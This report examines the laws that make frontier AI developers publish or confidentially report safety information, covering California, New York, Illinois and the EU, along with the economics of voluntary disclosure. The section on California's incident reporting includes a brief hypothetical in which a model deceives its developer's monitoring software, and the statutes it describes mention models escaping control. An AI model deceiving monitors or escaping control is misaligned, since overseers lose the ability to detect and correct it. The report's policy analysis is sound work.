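# Mandatory public disclosure of frontier AI safety information: effects on welfare and on government enforcement

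## What frontier AI developers know, and what the law makes them publish

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they hold nearly all the evidence on how dangerous their models are. Their staff run most of the safety tests, usually before the public has access to the model, and the companies keep the logs of what it did while employees were using it. Outsiders can question the released model, but that is a poor way to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon if its safeguards were removed.

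If a frontier AI model caused severe harm, most of the victims would be people who had never dealt with its developer. In response to this problem, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a statute between September 2025 and July 2026 that requires frontier AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and a summary of what their tests found. The European Union has comparable rules, but the fullest documents go to officials. Nobody has yet measured the overall effect of any of these laws on society. All four regimes divide what developers know between documents for the public and documents for officials, but they differ on which information goes where.

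### Safety information and who receives it

Safety information is what a developer knows about its models' dangerous capabilities, test results, safeguards and incidents. For example, a model's ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software is a dangerous capability, and its success in 12 of 40 trials is a test result. Safeguards include the filter that blocks requests for such attacks and the security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. An incident would be a user getting past the filter and causing a hospital to lose its records.

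A developer can publish some of this and withhold the rest. An announcement that a model has "advanced cyber capabilities" is hard to use without the figures of 12 and 40. Even with those figures, a reader can tell little about the danger to hospitals without knowing how often the filter fails.

Who receives the information matters as much. Under public disclosure, the developer makes the information available to everyone, for example by posting its test results on its website, where a hospital's IT manager, a journalist and a rival company can all read them. Under confidential reporting, the developer sends the results to a government body, which keeps them private or publishes only a summary. An auditor is an outside specialist whom the developer allows to examine its records, and who then reports whether the company has done what it claims. Verification is a check of this kind by someone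 other than the developer.

### Welfare, and how two policies can interact

Welfare is the total of benefits minus costs to everyone affected, including people who neither make nor buy the product. If an airport adds night flights worth $10 million to airlines and passengers, and the noise costs the neighbours $4 million in lost sleep, welfare rises by $6 million although the neighbours are worse off. The neighbours' loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale, so neither the price of tickets nor the demand for them reflects it.

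The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million a year, save it $2 million in expected lawsuits and lost business, and prevent $50 million in expected harm to other people. Installing it would raise welfare by $42 million, but the developer would lose $8 million and so has no commercial reason to install it. Much of the argument over disclosure is about whether publishing those figures would lead anyone to change what the developer gains or loses by installing the safeguard.

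A government could change it directly, by setting rules and fining those who break them. The second question about disclosure is therefore how it combines with enforcement. Two policies are substitutes if having one lowers the added value of the other, and complements if having one raises it. A raincoat and an umbrella are substitutes, since a person already wearing the coat gains little from the umbrella. A speed camera and a speeding fine are complements, because few drivers fear being photographed if there is no fine, or fear a fine if the police can seldom prove they were speeding.

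Numbers make the definition exact. Let enforcement alone prevent harm worth 30 and publication alone prevent harm worth 20. If the two together prevent 40, then publication adds only 10 once enforcement exists, against 20 without it, and they are substitutes. If together they prevent 70, publication adds 40, and they are complements. Writing B for the harm prevented, the two are complements when

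B(both) − B(enforcement only) > B(publication only) − B(neither),

and substitutes when the inequality runs the other way. A legislature may still want both of two substitutes. In the first case publication is worth having so long as it costs less than 10.

### The four regimes compared

California's statute is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces it in full in the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The other two American texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The binding law in Europe is the EU AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details one way to comply with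 it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
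| Public | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same, plus a state list of large developers | Same as New York, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and of each model's risk report, where necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
| Government only | Incident reports; periodic summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Unredacted framework and risk reports; incident reports; further documents on request |
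| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
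| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The American statutes share two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, which states the risks they test for, the thresholds at which they act and what they then do, and include risk results in the transparency report that accompanies a new model. A smaller company that crossed the computing threshold would have to publish a page with its web address, the model's release date, languages and intended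 uses, and a few similar items. It would also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause in each state names only large developers, so under these clauses the smaller company risks no fine for failing to do so.

All three states also limit the subject to "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. A fraud that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would not qualify, and neither would a chatbot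 that harmed hundreds of users one at a time. Developers know a good deal about these smaller dangers, but the statutes do not require them to disclose it.

The *EU AI Act* applies its extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. It has no revenue test that exempts small companies, although the Code lets small and medium-sized firms comply in simpler ways.

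### What California makes public and what goes to the emergency office

SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it applies, how it reviews those thresholds and mitigations before releasing a model, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

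The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A developer must describe its approach to mitigation, but a brief description of a weak approach might well satisfy the clause. The developer must also comply with what it has written, and failure to do so is itself a violation. In effect, each developer writes its own regulation, and publication fixes the wording. The state's Attorney General can more easily enforce a promise never to release a model above some capability threshold without a named safeguard than a promise to "consider appropriate measures".

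Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. Most large developers already publish system cards, which can serve as the report. Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

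Reports of incidents, and of the risks of models that a company uses only internally, go not to the public but to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request.

A hypothetical case shows what information goes through each of the two routes. A large developer finishes training a model in January, starts using it for its own research, and begins selling access in July. In February, outside any test, the model deceives the company's monitoring software in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 classes this as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. The report only has to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description,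 and whether it arose from internal use. The developer also sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The public learns none of this in February. No transparency report is due until July, because the Act requires one only when a developer "deploys" a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. The July report does not have to cover past incidents, though it would breach the rule on false statements if it described the model's risks misleadingly. The public eventually gets only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, in an annual report that the Office must send to the legislature and the governor starting on 1 January 2027.

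Developers' frameworks and transparency reports make three of the four kinds of safety information public, at least for models on sale. They summarize capabilities and test results and outline safeguards. Information about incidents, the fourth kind, becomes public only in aggregate. The legislature explained in the statute's closing section that details in incident reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

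Even the duty to report confidentially is narrow. Apart from the deception described above, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone. The whistleblower provisions in the same bill use a slightly wider definition, which includes theft of weights that causes property loss. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents who give the Attorney General or federal authorities evidence of a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act. This is one of the few ways safety information can reach a Californian official without the developer summarising it first.

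### Where New York and Illinois depart from California

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. They are nearly so, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A court could one day interpret the two requirements differently.

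New York's law differs more clearly from California's in its deadline for reporting an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that developers have 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. California's period starts on discovery of the incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot easily postpone the deadline by prolonging its internal inquiry.

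New York also created an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the Act, and large developers pay its costs. Each must file a statement of its identity, ownership and contacts before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and the office publishes a list of those who have filed. The office can also make rules, which matters more for what is public and what stays confidential. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and the Act gives after-the-fact information about incidents as an example. New York could therefore make incident information public without a new statute.

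New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The final Act reduced those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Unlike Illinois, New York also did not adopt a counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter.

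Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside verification. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety Measures Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls SB 315 the first law in the United States to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the sections on frameworks and reports. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The later discussion of independent checks considers whether such audits repair the weaknesses of self-reporting.

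Illinois made a smaller change that bears directly on enforcement by having developers report incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, as well as to the state's emergency management agency. In Illinois, California and New York, only the Attorney General can sue for the main civil penalties. In California, the incident report goes first to an office that cannot bring that suit. That office may pass the report to other state agencies but doesn't have to. New York's office must "consider" sending reports to the Attorney General.

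### The European arrangement

Under the European rules, developers send their main document to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, and the public receives an abridged version. California has developers publish the main document and send officials short supplements on incidents and internal use.

A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The developer must also supply a Model Report, the fuller counterpart of the American transparency report, by the time a model goes on the market. The AI Office may allow the report to be up to 15 business days late if the developer acts in good faith and files an interim version. The report must justify the judgment that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also cover developments that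 change the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture or a model whose step-by-step reasoning is harder for humans to read. Frameworks must include an estimate, which no American statute requires, of when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far.

Signatories have to publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish anything about a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, certain existing ones. European officials may therefore know much more than Californian officials, even though European citizens may have a weaker right to information than Californians do. In practice, a developer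 that sells in both places will publish the documents California requires, and Europeans can read them too.

Even this limited publication depends on the Code, which providers can choose not to sign. The Act itself, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but Article 55 does not require them to publish their safety tests. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a publication duty for every provider of a general-purpose model, but it covers a summary of training content rather than safety tests.

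Europe requires more detail in incident reports than the American states do, but allows more time for some of them. The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report must include the chain of events and the model's part in it. The developer must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. The Code also covers the theft of a model's weights when nobody is injured, which California's definition does not, and lists weight theft as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

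The EU's maximum penalties are much larger than California's. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, a developer that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, faces at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of its revenue. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the same fine would be 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. These are ceilings, and none of the three states defines what counts as one violation, so a prosecutor might count several in a single episode. Even so, it would take 600 violations at the California maximum to match the EU fine. The Commission could not impose these fines until recently. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but its enforcement powers began only a year later, according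 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The origin of the approach and the federal position

The American model goes back to September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and convened a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in final form in June 2025, favoured letting developers manage their risks while requiring them to open their work to scrutiny through disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It summed up this approach as "trust but verify".

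Wiener had a new bill before the legislature, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how he amended it the following month to include the report's findings. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the Act adopts key elements of the report, and the Act's opening findings credit the working group by name. The Act relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. A developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it may lawfully use none. A requirement for an independent audit came later, in Illinois.

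Newsom presented the law as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. There was still no such framework when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. According to IAPP, the White House had already sought to limit the effect of state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, through lawsuits by the Department of Justice and cuts in federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts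 it.

The states also allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California and New York may each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer may then comply with that rule instead, although New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept only a federal substitute that also required independent audits.

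## Whether developers would publish safety information without being required to

A duty to publish safety information would change little if developers published the same information anyway. One economic argument, which economists call unraveling, implies that they would. A company with good test results gains by showing them to customers, who then grow suspicious of companies that have shown nothing. The next-best company has to publish to escape that suspicion, and so on, until only the company with the worst results has not published.

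The unraveling argument, that firms disclose voluntarily because buyers assume the worst about those that stay silent, rests on assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. The most important is that customers bear the harm from a bad product, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people who are not the developer's customers. Before the American laws applied, most leading developers published some safety information, but often late, in vague terms or with large gaps.

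### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the logic with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He cannot lie, but he may state only a minimum or say nothing. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

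To prove the general result, suppose that sellers with two different qualities both stay silent. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay a price between the values of the two products. The better seller then receives less than its product is worth and would do better to disclose. The same reasoning applies to a silent group of any size, because unless its members are all equally good, at least one is better than average. Buyers only have to work out who would gain from saying nothing, so they need no past experience of the seller. The result also holds when the seller has no competitors.

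Milgrom reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), using what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, and the buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every sequential equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which each side acts in its own interest and the buyer draws sensible conclusions from what he hears. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

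Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying is enough. Adding a duty to disclose might even do harm, because firms that fear lawsuits over omissions would bury important facts in irrelevant detail. On Grossman's premises, California would have needed only SB 53's ban on false statements, not its duty to publish. But he warned readers to treat his conclusion with "extreme caution", since the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

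The argument holds only if four things are true. Buyers must know that the firm has the information. The firm must be able to disclose it for free, in a form that others can check. Buyers must read silence as bad news. And the buyers must be the people whom a bad product would hurt, so that they would pay less for it.

### Five developers

Suppose five hypothetical developers sell models with expected harms of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Buyers would pay 100 minus the harm they expect to suffer. They know the five figures but not which developer has which. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it for free.

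If all five developers stay silent, expected harm averages 40 and every model sells for 60. The safest developer can sell its model for 100 by disclosing, a gain of 40. The average harm among the other four is then 50, so a silent developer's model sells for only 50. The developer with a harm of 20 now gains 30 by disclosing. The table shows each step until the process ends.

| Developer's expected harm | Price if it discloses | Price if it stays silent when its turn comes | Gain from disclosing | Gain if buyers bear only a tenth of the harm |
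|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last developer may as well stay silent, because buyers have already worked out its figure.

If buyers instead bear only a tenth of the harm, strangers bear the rest, and disclosure costs 5, no developer gains by disclosing. When every developer is silent, buyers expect to suffer harm of 4 and pay 96. The safest developer could charge 100 if it disclosed, but it would spend 5 to gain 4. The others would gain even less, so all stay silent. Even if buyers expected the safest developer to disclose, and so paid silent developers only 95, it would only break even by disclosing.

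Write s for the share of the harm that buyers bear, H for the average harm among silent developers, h for a developer's own harm and c for the cost of disclosing. A developer discloses when

s × (H − h) > c.

If disclosure costs 5, the safest developer in the example discloses first only if buyers bear more than an eighth of the harm. Neither the cost nor the harm to outsiders would prevent disclosure alone. If buyers bore all the harm, four of the five developers would still pay 5 to disclose, and if disclosure were free, a developer would disclose even for a gain of 1. But when most of the harm falls on outsiders, a small cost is enough to stop every developer from disclosing.

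A very large share of the harm from a frontier model may fall on outsiders. A firm that buys access to a model for writing software has little more to fear from an engineered epidemic than anyone else does. In the example, the most dangerous model causes 80 more units of harm than the safest, of which 8 fall on buyers and 72 on outsiders. Liability could give investors a reason to care about outsiders' injuries, because the developer would have to pay for them.

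A regulator could also act as the sceptical reader on the strangers' behalf. Milgrom described persuasion games with regulators as well as shoppers in mind. But a regulator's scepticism matters to a developer only if the regulator can grant or refuse something the developer wants, and none of the three state laws requires an official's approval before a model is released.

### Costs and proof

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of disclosure by company managers keeps all of Grossman's premises except free disclosure. A manager knows something about the firm's value and can reveal it at a fixed cost, for instance because rivals will use the information. Because investors know about this cost, they cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or merely news too modest to justify the expense. Managers therefore reveal only news above some threshold, which rises with the cost. If disclosing cost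 15 in the five-developer example, with buyers again bearing all the harm, only the first three developers would disclose. The fourth would gain only 10 by disclosing, so it would stay silent with the fifth, and both would sell at 30.

Publishing safety information can harm a frontier developer's business. A detailed account of how a model passed or failed a test may reveal to rivals how the model was trained and to attackers what to try, and lawyers can quote it in court. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to stay silent even where the public would benefit from the information.

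Developers' silence is not by itself a reason to require disclosure, however. In the original example, the five prices add up to 300 whether everyone discloses or nobody does, because disclosure only moves money from the more dangerous developers to the safer ones. A law that made all five spend 5 on disclosure would cost 25 in total. It would raise welfare only if the information changed what someone did, for example if buyers avoided the worst model or its developer improved it.

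Buyers must also be able to check what sellers tell them. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. The claim is useless because nobody can verify it, in part because nobody knows what "best" means. An AI company's statement that it has tested a model extensively for safety has the same problem. A statement of how often the model completed a specific task is easier to check, but only for someone with access to the model and the expertise to repeat the test.

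Grossman suggested that sellers who cannot prove their quality offer warranties. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but he can see when it breaks down, so a full warranty against breakdown protects him whatever the quality. In Grossman's model, buyers infer that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. He was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more often. Warranties are an even weaker remedy for catastrophic risk, because a warranty given to customers does not compensate anyone else, and a developer might be unable to pay for a disaster that killed thousands.

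### Doubt about what the developer knows

Buyers can infer bad news from a firm's silence only if they are sure the firm has information to disclose. In 1985, Ronald Dye dropped this assumption by modeling some firms as having no information. Benedikt Franke and Dirk Simons explain in *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that outsiders then cannot tell a firm hiding bad news from one with no news, so the firm with bad news stays silent to be priced like the other.

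Suppose that in the five-developer example buyers bear all the harm and disclosure is free, but half the developers at each level of danger have no test results. Out of every ten developers, five have nothing to disclose, and their models are worth 60 on average. Two more have found expected harms of 60 and 80 and do not disclose them. Buyers cannot tell these seven apart, so they pay the average value of the seven models, (5 × 60 + 2 × 30) / 7, or about 51. The three tested developers with harms of 0, 20 and 40 disclose, because they can then get at least 60. The two with bad results receive 51 for models that informed buyers would value at 40 and 20, at the expense of the untested developers, who get 51 instead of 60.

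Developers have less reason to withhold bad results when more developers are known to have results. If only one developer in ten lacked results, the price a silent developer could get would fall to about 34, and only a developer with a harm of 80 would still withhold its results.

Inconclusive tests have the same effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test occasionally fails to show whether a good is high or low quality. The seller announces a high result and says nothing after a low one, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a low result or an inconclusive one.

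This premise is particularly doubtful for AI, because methods of testing for dangerous capabilities are new and outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run. If a system card does not mention whether a model can evade monitoring, the developer may have found that it can, obtained an unclear result, or never tested for it. Requiring developers to summarise their assessments reduces uncertainty about the tests they ran, but it could also give them a reason not to test, as the next section discusses.

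### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Even a reader who knows that the firm has the information may not ask why it is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory games in which a sender chose whether to reveal information to a receiver. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders revealed nothing. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

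Suppose that buyers in the five-developer example kept paying 60 for a silent developer's model, no matter which others had disclosed. The developers with harms of 60 and 80 would stay silent and receive 20 and 40 more, respectively, than their models were worth. The safer developers would disclose as before, so the market would look fairly open even though buyers could not see the harms of the two most dangerous models.

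The public may not get enough feedback to learn what an AI developer's silence about safety means, because catastrophes are rare and people may never find out what a missing test result would have shown. By contrast, someone who repeatedly eats at a restaurant that conceals its hygiene grade may fall ill and learn that a hidden grade is probably a bad one. Professional readers such as journalists and safety researchers may be more sceptical than students in laboratory experiments, but they can affect a developer's income only if its customers or investors listen to them.

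Readers also have limited time. In a variant of his game, Milgrom assumed that the buyer could take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. Similarly, a developer with 50 test results whose customers will read only five would show them the best five. A rational customer would conclude that the other 45 are no better than the worst of those five, but would learn nothing more about them. Milgrom's main theorem also assumes that the buyer can verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, but a customer cannot verify such a claim about a system card.

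### How buyers used information about AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on AI. It simulated a market in which some AI systems were "lemons", the economists' term for products that look sound but are not. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, ten each on spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

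Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw each system's accuracy score. The score helped but could mislead, because a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. Only a further group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

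The accuracy scores helped when lemons were not too common. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct decision. On a ten-decision task, the scores raised their earnings by about 36 coins when three of the ten systems were lemons and 24 when six were, or roughly one extra correct decision. When nine were lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Only four systems then had a high score, and three of those were lemons, so even a careful participant who chose among the four had a one-in-four chance of picking the good one. The group with full information earned 91 coins more per task than the group with none.

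People did not delegate more often when they saw accuracy scores, but they chose better systems when they did. The group that could identify the good system still delegated only 58% of its decisions and earned roughly a fifth less than it could have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

These results support one part of the unraveling argument, that buyers reward quality when they can see it, even imperfectly. The experiment does not test whether developers would reveal quality, because the researchers set every system's label. No seller chose to stay silent, and no participant had to interpret a seller's silence. Participants also bore the whole loss from picking a lemon, the condition least likely to hold for catastrophic risk.

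### What AI developers published voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest record of voluntary publication, though it covers much besides safety. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and effects. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies between editions.

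Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that developers released when the researchers asked for it. This fits Grossman's point that a buyer who knows which few facts matter can ask for them, and that disclosure laws look most useful when buyers do not know what to ask. But if unraveling had been complete, the scores would have clustered at the high end, with perhaps one silent company at the bottom. Instead, they were spread from 14 to 95.

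Developers sometimes published system or model cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. These cases show that large developers could release a model without first publishing a safety document and not lose enough business to deter them, but they don't prove that any company was hiding a bad result.

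Publication is also uneven among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded on the Hugging Face website on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had fields devoted to safety. Many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the model had been tested or when its safeguards failed.

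Chae and colleagues found that more popular models did not have more thorough documentation, and that thoroughness depended mainly on the developer. If users strongly rewarded openness, one might expect the best-documented models to attract more downloads. The finding is only suggestive evidence that the reward is weak, because the study measured thoroughness by counting keywords, and users may value documentation but still choose a model for its performance or size.

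The leading developers' safety frameworks are the documents closest to what the American laws now require. Twelve companies published them after developers promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

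All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure it. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" let companies decide later whether to pause development. In Grossman's market, such wording would bring no advantage, because a sceptical reader would treat "we may consider pausing" as no promise to pause, just as a buyer would assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

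The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, taken from industries with decades of practice. The researchers also graded whether companies made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and a company may do more than it promises. But the standard does not explain why some companies scored lower than others. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company 20%. So at least one developer was willing to publish each of these stronger commitments, and the others did not feel obliged to match it.

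A safety framework contains promises as well as facts. A developer that states a firm threshold for pausing gives up some freedom of action, which may explain some of the vagueness in these frameworks better than a wish to conceal does. Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments without a log of changes. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, which makes weakened commitments easier to spot but does not forbid them.

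## Whether a duty to publish discourages safety testing

A company can avoid publishing a bad test result by not running the test. A law that makes developers disclose what they know may therefore lead them to test less, leaving both developers and the legislature with less evidence about dangerous models.

The argument is sound in theory, but it applies only to tests that a company does not need for its own purposes and that the law does not require. The European Union requires the developers of the largest models to test them. California, New York and Illinois only require large developers to run the tests they promised in their own safety frameworks.

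### Why firms test more when they may stay silent

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the fullest treatment of this question. It models firms that each sell a different product and do not at first know how much harm it causes. Each firm can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by firm. Consumers know how harm varies across products, but not how much harm any one product causes or whether its maker has tested it. A firm that has tested its product can prove the result. In the basic version of the model, firms pay no compensation for harm.

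Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that has tested must publish whatever it found. Consumers therefore infer that a silent firm did not test, and they assume its product causes average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes a good result and hides a bad one, so consumers assume that a silent firm's product causes somewhat more harm than average. They don't assume the worst, because the firm may not have tested, and unraveling therefore stops partway, as in Dye's model.

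If the amount of testing were fixed, mandatory disclosure would clearly be better than voluntary disclosure. Consumers would avoid products with bad results and would not avoid untested ones out of excessive suspicion. But testing is worth more to a firm that is allowed to withhold the results, because it can hide a bad result and because consumers will suspect it of hiding one if it does not test.

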